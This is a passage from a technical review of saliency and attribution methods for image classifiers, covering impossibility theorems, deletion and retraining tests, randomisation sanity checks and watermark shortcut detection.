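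Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by giving attributions to the biases as well. For any ReLU network, the score equals gradient times input, summed over the inputs, plus each bias times the derivative of the score with respect to that bias. In the running example, this is 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The gradient (1, 1) and the bias term −0.5, which they together call full-gradients, are constant throughout the region and give the exact score when combined with the image.

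Full-gradients are less helpful in the saturating example, S = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) with a = b = 1. Both patches have a derivative of zero, so full-gradients assign the whole score of 1 to the constant at the front of the formula. This describes the formula correctly but doesn't show which patches mattered. For convolutional networks, whose bias terms have positions in the image, Srinivas and Fleuret merge the input and bias terms into a single map called FullGrad. This map again has one number per pixel, so the theorem applies to it too, and they present it as an approximation.

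The theorem doesn't rule out either property by itself. Completeness isn't needed to measure sensitivities, but anyone who wants shares should expect them to vary with the image. Gradient times input does worst because in a network with biases it generally has neither property.

### When a complete map is no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can learn from the attributions how the classifier behaves near the image. For example, the user may want to know whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the score at all.

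Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up, in the usual sense. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of one function per pixel, each pixel's share depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

A classifier that takes a single pixel as input is enough to show the problem. Suppose the pixel has brightness x = 0.5 and the reference is black.

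| Score | Attribution | Effect of slightly brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | The score rises |
| min(1.25x, 0.5) | 0.5 | The score stays the same |
| min(1.5x, 1 − x) | 0.5 | The score falls |

All three classifiers score 0 on black and 0.5 on the image, so every complete method must give the pixel 0.5. That value does not show how the score would change if the pixel got brighter. The example extends by linearity to images with many pixels, because the pixel keeps the same share if the others do not affect the score.

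Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the image and any attribution, some classifier has both. They make two assumptions:

- The pixel can take values on either side of its current one, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black reference meets this condition unless the pixel is itself almost black.
- The possible classifiers include those that behave in the chosen way near the image and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

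Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the classifier behaves in a certain way. The rule's sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the probability that it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence. Under the two assumptions, every rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where both probabilities are for the least favourable classifier. Tossing a coin without looking at the map gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

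The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete and doesn't use a reference. For the three classifiers in the table, the gradient is 1, 0 and −1, which correctly describes each one. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient can perfectly distinguish a pixel that affects the score from one that doesn't.

The theorem's main limitation is that it concerns the worst case. It shows that misleading classifiers exist, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested convolutional networks trained on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test images and sampled ten pixels. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output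 with what the attribution suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the direction of the change, and whether it was unusually large, about as well as guessing.

Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which are not complete, did no better on images, although they sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data. The image results are therefore poor evidence that completeness caused the failures. The experiment also changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment did not test them.

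*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising when an additive explanation fails to describe a highly nonlinear model, and gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. This objection understates the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, whose counterexamples can be as simple as min(1.5x, 1 − x), a line with one bend. But the remedy in *Sum-of-Parts* of attributing the output to groups of features addresses a real problem. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, a bicycle remains recognisable if any one pixel is missing but is much harder to recognise without a wheel. One cannot work out the wheel's importance from the importance of its individual pixels.

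The theorem also does not rule out running the classifier repeatedly on altered images. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 0.01 for every 0.01 change in a pixel, and the user wants to know whether changing the pixel by up to 0.05 can shift the output by 0.01. For one pixel, their formula gives a better than 90% chance of detecting this after five runs, without false alarms. For ten pixels that may vary together, it requires about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially as more pixels are added. This is practical for testing a few pixels or a known watermark, but not for searching the whole photograph.

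### Deletion and insertion curves

If the theory does not single out one method, it seems natural to let the classifier decide. Many researchers compare maps by removing the pixels that each map ranks highest and measuring what happens to the output. The procedure is called pixel-flipping or deletion:

1. Rank the pixels or patches by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked few percent with a fill, run the classifier and record the output.
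3. Repeat with the next few percent until the whole image is covered.
4. Plot the output against the fraction removed and calculate the area under the curve.

Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first. If a map ranks the important pixels highest, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the output curve is good. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both measures.

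In the running example with a black fill, removing a first takes the score from 0.7 to 0, and it stays at 0 after b is removed. Removing b first takes it from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0. The areas under these two curves are 0.175 and 0.425, and lower is better. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and both occlusion maps all rank a above b, so all four get 0.175. The test uses only the order of the attributions, so it doesn't distinguish these four methods even though they disagree about whether b supports the class. The gradient gives both patches the same value, so its result depends on how one breaks the tie.

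The test is also circular, since its first step is an occlusion measurement. An occlusion map made with the same fill and patches will always rank first the patch whose removal lowers the score most. For example, suppose a classifier responds to a bright patch a and a dark patch b with score S = 1 + a − b, where black is 0 and white is 1. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 1.2. Covering a with black lowers the score by 0.6, while covering b with black raises it by 0.4. With white, covering a raises the score by 0.4 and covering b lowers it by 0.6, so the patch ranked first depends on the fill.

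| Map | Area when deleting with black | Area when deleting with white |
|---|---|---|
| Black occlusion (0.6, −0.4) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| White occlusion (−0.4, 0.6) | 1.35 | 0.85 |

Each map scores better than the other when the removal test replaces pixels with the same fill used to compute that map. Both maps describe the classifier correctly, so neither result is evidence that one is more faithful than the other.

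Results for real networks fit this pattern. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) compares RISE with a modified version, RISE+, using the ordinary deletion score and a score modified to match RISE+, called Deletion+. On ResNet-50, RISE+ improved on RISE by 25.0% under Deletion+ but only 13.8% under ordinary deletion. On VGG-16, the improvements were 15.8% and 6.6%. RISE+ did better on both scores, so its advantage doesn't come entirely from using a matching score. The larger margins under Deletion+ could mean that it is the more accurate test or that it favours maps made in a similar way, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

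Deletion also shares a problem with occlusion maps, because the classifier may respond to the fill itself. To expose this, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random ranking to a pixel-flipping comparison and concluded that unnatural images and lost information both contribute to the drop in the classifier's score. A steep curve may therefore mean that a map scatters its top pixels in a way that badly damages the image.

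*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives an example in which the shape of the curve is informative. Removed pixels were filled by simple inpainting to avoid visible artefacts. Integrated gradients made the output fall by far the fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, small changes that fool a network without removing what a person would recognise, and notes that occlusion and LRP did not produce them. If this explanation is right, the steep initial drop shows that integrated gradients finds pixels where changes strongly affect the output, which is not the same as finding the evidence for the class. This difference would not be visible from the area alone.

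### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered training images so that the altered test images should not be unfamiliar to it. If accuracy on the test images falls sharply, the removed pixels should have been important. Poolpol and colleagues report that several attribution methods scored close to a random ranking in this test.

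Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the new network ROAR trains after removing pixels may rely on parts of the image that the original network ignored. Suppose every dog in a dataset wears a collar, and either the face or the collar is enough to identify the class. The original network uses only the face, so a faithful map marks only the face. Once ROAR removes the faces, the new network learns to use the collars and its accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map scores poorly. A map that marks both the face and the collar would score better, even though the original network never used the collar.

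ROAR therefore measures whether the removed pixels carry information about the class that a network can't find elsewhere in the image. The score describes the images and a newly trained classifier rather than the original one. This makes the near-random results hard to interpret, because the maps may have missed what the original networks used, or the new networks may have found the same information elsewhere.

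A later test, ROAD (Remove And Debias), keeps the original network and fills the removed areas with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make them less conspicuous. It removes pixels once from most to least important and once in reverse, then averages the difference in output between the two orders. Keeping the original network avoids explaining the wrong classifier, but the result still depends on the choice of fill.

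### How far a stated protocol helps

Removal scores have a reasonable defence. If the classifier, fill, patch size and output are all fixed, the area under a deletion curve is a well-defined measure of a map for that classifier. If a company wants to know which map finds, with the fewest patches, the areas whose blurring changes its detector's output, a deletion test measures exactly that. Comparisons between methods may also depend less on the fill than the theory suggests. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels to compare ten methods on four network architectures, and report that the trends stayed the same with blur, noise and other fills.

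Poolpol and colleagues found more mixed results in their breast MRI study from September 2026. They trained a vision transformer to classify scans, using 792 of 1,022 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. They then removed patches in steps of 5% and recorded the classifier's confidence. They either filled the removed patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image, or used attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the transformer's computation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the maps, where lower is better.

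| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the protocol, but their results support a narrower claim about the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM were ahead of the other methods with every fill. Gradient Attention Rollout led with black, Grad-CAM led with white and with the lowest intensity, and the two tied under attention masking, but the gaps between them were well within the margins of error.

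The fill had a much larger effect on how far the methods differed from a random ranking. With black, the best method beat the random ranking by 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat it by 0.176. Black was outside the range of values in real scans, so it probably damaged the output whichever patches it covered. Someone who tested only with black might have concluded that all of these maps were hardly better than random.

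The choice of class also mattered. Attention rollout ignores the class, so for a fairer comparison Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes. This raised Grad-CAM's area from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than attention rollout's 0.413, so much of Grad-CAM's earlier lead had come from targeting a specific class. The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues leave open whether the ranking would hold for a stronger model.

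In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) required comparison with maps that ignore the classifier. Their detector looks for AI-generated photographs in online marketplace reviews, where people can use fake pictures to claim refunds. The three control maps were random values, a blob in the centre of the image and the image's edges. They blurred regions in order of importance and counted a map as successful only if the 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the random map lay above zero.

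On 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area, 12 of the 15 real methods succeeded. On 60 fully generated images, 8 did. RISE and occlusion led on both sets, and neither the centre blob nor the edge map succeeded on either. No variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage, although Grad-CAM had been among the best methods on breast scans. This may be because signs of AI generation tend to be spread over the whole picture, while a lesion is in one place.

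With an earlier version of the detector, however, the same methods produced no map with a measurable advantage over the random one. That version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and its output hardly responded to the images, so there was little for a map to explain. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of methods depends as much on the detector as on the methods.

They also acknowledge that their test is circular, because it removes regions by blurring them, and so does their version of occlusion, which took one of the top places. When they tested the earlier detector with the average colour instead of blur, the advantage of their region-based methods became a disadvantage. They did not repeat this check on the final detector, so nobody knows whether the leading methods would keep their places with another fill.

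The same experiment shows that the test uses little of a map beyond the order of its values, even when those values are negative. RISE had the largest advantage on the edited photographs, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive values. The other 195 would have been blank if drawn as heatmaps showing only evidence that the picture was fake.

The maps ranked differently again when Kuturin and colleagues checked how often each map's highest point fell inside the area that the editing tool was asked to change. The edge map, which uses no information from the detector, did best at 65%, ahead of occlusion at 60.5%.

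Some scores are even easier to satisfy. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) examines common scores for Grad-CAM and similar class-activation maps. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so that only the highlighted areas remain visible, and measures how much the class probability falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. Complexity favors maps that highlight little, so a map of zeros gets a perfect score.

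A combined score, ADCC, is meant to prevent this. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities based on Average Drop, Complexity and Coherency. Coherency measures how similar the method's maps are for the original and masked images. Domeniconi and colleagues showed that a trivial map can still score well. Its value is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so it only dims the photograph, and the classifier may still recognise the image. If the probability doesn't fall and the method gives the same map for the masked image, the three quantities are 1, 0.5 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.75. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the trivial map scored comparably to real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

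ROAD and ARCC both correctly gave the trivial maps low scores. ARCC is a new score by Domeniconi and colleagues that replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the combination. ROAD uses only a map's ranking of the pixels, while ARCC also uses the map's values. On artificial images where the researchers knew which pixels determined the class, Average Drop agreed least with the correct answer. A score should at least rate trivial maps low, but one that does can still favour maps made with a fill similar to its own.

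Even a sensible score can be unreliable for individual images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability measures that psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results. They found that scores for saliency maps could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and that differences in how papers calculate them can change the results significantly. A small difference in average score is therefore a poor reason to trust one method over another for a particular photograph.

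Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) go further in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*. After comparing a range of methods and metrics, they argue that existing scores depend on hidden assumptions and do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison. The claim that the comparison is not meaningful is too strong if it covers tests with a stated purpose, since the company with the detector does learn something useful from a deletion test. They also conclude that the maps themselves provide too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes or the effect of modifying an image.

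The usual tests track only one class, which is part of the problem when a map explains a relationship between classes. Elisha and colleagues propose a score for maps that explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". It blacks out the highlighted areas and measures how far the probability of "shih-tzu" then exceeds that of "husky". This matches the test to the user's question, but because it uses black, it still favours maps that agree with black occlusion.

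## Whether a map changes when the classifier changes

Unlike deletion tests, which alter the image, another kind of test damages the classifier and compares its maps of the same image before and after. If the damage destroys what the classifier has learned, a map that explains the classifier should change. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, does not meet this minimum requirement. Its output often outlines the object and can look like a good saliency map, but it depends only on the image, so it would be the same for any classifier.

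### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into two tests. The weight test works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map of an image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
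4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained.

The label test compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network could only memorise its labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if maps of CT scans stayed the same after diagnoses were assigned at random, they could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

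They ran the weight test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and ran both tests on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Two of their four similarity measures were rank correlations, which compare how the pixels rank by attribution, one with signs and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check the scale, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

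| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change at once, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit remains visible |

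Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. However, the result for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure used. By SSIM, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

The running example, S = max(0, a + b − 0.5) with a = 1 and b = 0.2, reproduces the mixed result for gradient times input. If the weights (1, 1) are replaced with the arbitrary values (2, −3), the ReLU stays on, the gradient becomes (2, −3), and gradient times input changes from (1, 0.2) to (2, −0.6). Patch b now counts against the class, but a map of absolute values still shows a bright a and a dim b, because the gradient is multiplied by the brightness of the image. On a handwritten digit with a background of zeros, the background stays blank whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape always shows.

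For one bone X-ray, guided backpropagation gave practically indistinguishable maps for a trained network and for one with entirely random weights. But in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers changed. The bug may have affected the X-ray example too. Sixt and colleagues' own implementation still gave identical guided backpropagation maps after they randomised the last layer. That alone is a serious objection, because the last layer decides between the classes.

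### Why some maps ignore the later layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a network with one layer of random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image if there are enough filters.

For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively, so only their ReLUs are on. Each filter has two copies, one feeding the class score with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. The gradient is the sum of the active filters multiplied by these weights, which is zero. Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative weights and gets (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. Another class with all the weights reversed would get the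 same map. With random weights, the terms in the gradient cancel only partly, so the gradient looks like noise.

Small filters are important here because it takes fewer of them to cover all the directions in a small patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters are enough to recover 3 × 3 colour patches with an error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters reproduced a photograph of a cat. A random network with every hidden neuron connected to every pixel produced only noise, and even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller photograph it couldn't match a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution also recovered the image once the network included max-pooling.

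In a trained network the reconstruction is only partial, because the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the later layers random. The guided backpropagation map became more selective as they added trained convolutional layers, but adding the trained fully connected layers at the end made almost no difference. The method therefore depends on the network, mainly on its early layers.

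They also changed a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as "busby", a type of fur hat. The guided backpropagation map hardly changed. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but this is limited evidence that it tracks the class, because Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients also changed a lot between nearly identical images that all got the same label.

Some relevance rules lose information from the later layers for a different reason. Deep Taylor decomposition and the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 divide relevance only among positive contributions. In a example network with two neurons per layer, the left neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the left neuron in the layer below and 30% to the right one, while the right neuron passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. The table shows the relevance at each layer for two classes, one starting entirely on the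 left and the other entirely on the right.

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Difference on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 10 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) | 0.000006 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so the maps for the two classes soon become practically identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Negative entries can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150% of its relevance straight down and −50% to the other side, relevance would still be conserved, but the difference would double at each layer.

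Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by sending pairs of random relevance vectors backwards through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and computing the cosine similarity of each resulting pair (1 means the same direction). For most of the modified rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that avoided the problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's vectors converged too.

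Using the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers helps only partly. On VGG-16, the last layers could then strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but not change the fine detail within them. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) presents a broader theory that also covers guided backpropagation, to which the argument about non-negative matrices does not apply.

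### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can make a good method fail. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mostly to it, as a trained network should. Similar maps for the two networks therefore don't show that the method ignores the network.

They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of an image than a random network does. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In another, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For the trained networks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the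 relevant object, and their maps for random networks looked clearly different.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the narrower finding about later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with entirely random networks, so the early layers differed too. In the trained networks, those layers may have learned to filter out the baboon, which would fit Nie and colleagues' explanation. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but suspect this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad.

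The result can also depend on how signs are treated. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, cite a note by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that DeepLIFT and methods that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights.

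Binder and colleagues object mainly to using the similarity scores to rank methods. On ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the weight test, but clearly better in a removal test that replaced the highest-ranked areas with blurred copies. They acknowledge that the removal test is imperfect too. Guided backpropagation could do well in it because ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and blurring that object's edges lowers the classifier's score. The disagreement between the tests therefore doesn't show which is right, but Binder and colleagues also identify two problems with the weight test itself.

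One is that it rewards noise. Apart from small constants, SSIM multiplies a comparison of mean brightness by

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window and σ_AB is their covariance. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored both image and network and drew random pixels would get a nearly perfect score. Running it twice on the same network would expose it, but this check doesn't work for plain gradients, which look noisy but come out the same each time.

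The other problem is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when the classifier changes. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth lake, later layers can't use the lake, whether their weights are trained or random. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, and the LRP maps still showed a fish's outline and left the lake's surface blank.

Strong activations also tend to remain influential after weights are randomised. Suppose the activations in one region are ten times as strong as those in another region of equal size, and a neuron with random weights receives both. If the strong region raises the neuron's output, Binder and colleagues' formula gives only about a 3% chance that the weak region raises it more. Skip connections in ResNet-34 also carry signals around each block of layers. After the researchers randomised one late layer, the class scores were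 still strongly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map would not be expected to change much.

They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, not to compare methods that pass. They also suggest measuring changes only at pixels to which the unrandomised layers respond, and leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. The second refinement would have to be adapted to each type of network.

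*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new type of transformer, found that its maps changed considerably, and took this as a sign that they show what the model really sees. The test doesn't support that inference, because passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the map describes what the weights do. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and drew the resulting noise would also produce a new map after every change to the weights.

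### Marks on areas that cannot affect the score

According to Adebayo and colleagues, Grad-CAM passes the weight test, but it can mark parts of an image that don't affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), using a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps are 14 × 14 grids. They fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of these grids to the next layer, and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet. The top five rows still draw on most of the image because each cell responds to a large area, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) cannot affect any class score.

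The network still classified images reasonably well, with the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the unseen strip. One set combined ImageNet photographs and the other came from generative models.

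They measured the size of each map within the strip as a percentage of the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A faithful map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score √(54/224), or about 49%.

| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
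| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM can highlight a part of the image that the classifier doesn't see because it gives each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with the value 1 in the visible part and 3 in the unseen part, and the score is twice the value of the visible cell. The derivatives of the score are 2 and 0, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by this average and gets 1 and 3, so the unseen cell is the brightest on the map. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative and gets 2 and 0.

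Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that for a simple blocked network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, even in the area the network cannot see. The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but the experiment shows that they can have the same problem.

People rarely block part of a network on purpose, but an ordinary network with fully connected layers after its feature maps can also treat positions differently. Grad-CAM loses these differences because it averages the derivatives over all positions. In the networks CAM was designed for, the class score has the same derivative with respect to every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree.

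### Different maps for the same predictions

A map can also change when the predictions do not. Take any function g of the image and add it to every class score. Then

exp(S_k + g) / Σ_j exp(S_j + g) = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j) = P_k, but

∂(S_k + g)/∂x_i = ∂S_k/∂x_i + ∂g/∂x_i.

Adding the same function g of the image to every class score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every image, while the gradient of every class score changes by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020).

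For example, suppose an image has three patches with brightness a, b and c, where c is in the corner. The score for "dog" is a and the score for "cat" is b, so the gradient for "dog" is (1, 0, 0). Adding 5c to both scores changes it to (1, 0, 5), and the corner becomes the brightest part of the map, although it has no effect on any prediction. Adding a shared function therefore changes the plain gradient, whereas re-encoding the pixels, as Kindermans and colleagues did, changes gradient times input but not the plain gradient.

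The new map correctly shows that the corner affects the "dog" score, so Srinivas and Fleuret's conclusion that the gradients of individual class scores are "meaningless on their own" is too strong. But the map would mislead someone who wants to know why the network preferred "dog" to "cat". The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not penalize such a shared function. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could therefore produce networks with the same outputs around an image but very different score gradients.

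Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues note in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) that researchers have also deliberately altered gradient-based maps without changing the predictions.

Explaining the difference between two class scores removes the effect of a shared function. In the example, (a + 5c) − (b + 5c) = a − b, whose gradient is (1, −1, 0), so the corner disappears from the map. Subtracting the average over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, also removes the effect. Gradients and occlusion maps based on probabilities are unaffected by the shared function.

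## Whether maps reveal a clue planted in the training images

A classifier may learn to recognise a class by an unrelated clue, such as a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of that class. Users hope that saliency maps will expose such shortcuts. The best-known success comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its answers from its master's behaviour.

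The paper compares two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of program that collects statistics on small edge patterns and feeds them into a linear model. Their test results on horses were almost equal, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%, but their relevance maps showed that they worked differently. The neural network's map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one, and the benchmark's creators had not noticed.

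Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from the photographs, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the watermark had practically no effect on the neural network's output.

The map showed the researchers where to look, but the edits established that the classifier depended on the watermark. Without the edits, the bright corner on the map would be weaker evidence, because a saliency method might highlight anything bright and sharp-edged. Ruling that out requires maps of the same photographs for a second classifier that is identical except that it doesn't rely on the watermark. The neural network is only a partial control because it differed in design and training, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used a different relevance rule for it.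 Any of these differences could explain why its map didn't highlight the watermark. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) found the watermark on the relevance map of another neural network, VGG-16, and took this as confirmation that the network had learned the shortcut, but that inference needs the same control.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had a second success, this time with the neural network. They used a program to group the relevance maps of many photographs by similarity. One group of aeroplane maps marked the padding, the strips added at the borders to make pictures square. In aeroplane photographs these strips were mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, so here too an edit confirmed that the network used the clue marked in the maps.

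### One watermark and three kinds of training

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues supplied the missing control in *Feature salience* (2026). They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

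The table gives the average AUROC in percent. AUROC is the probability that a network assigns a higher dog score to a random dog image than to a random cat image, so guessing would give 50.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with half of each class watermarked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each class | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
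| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

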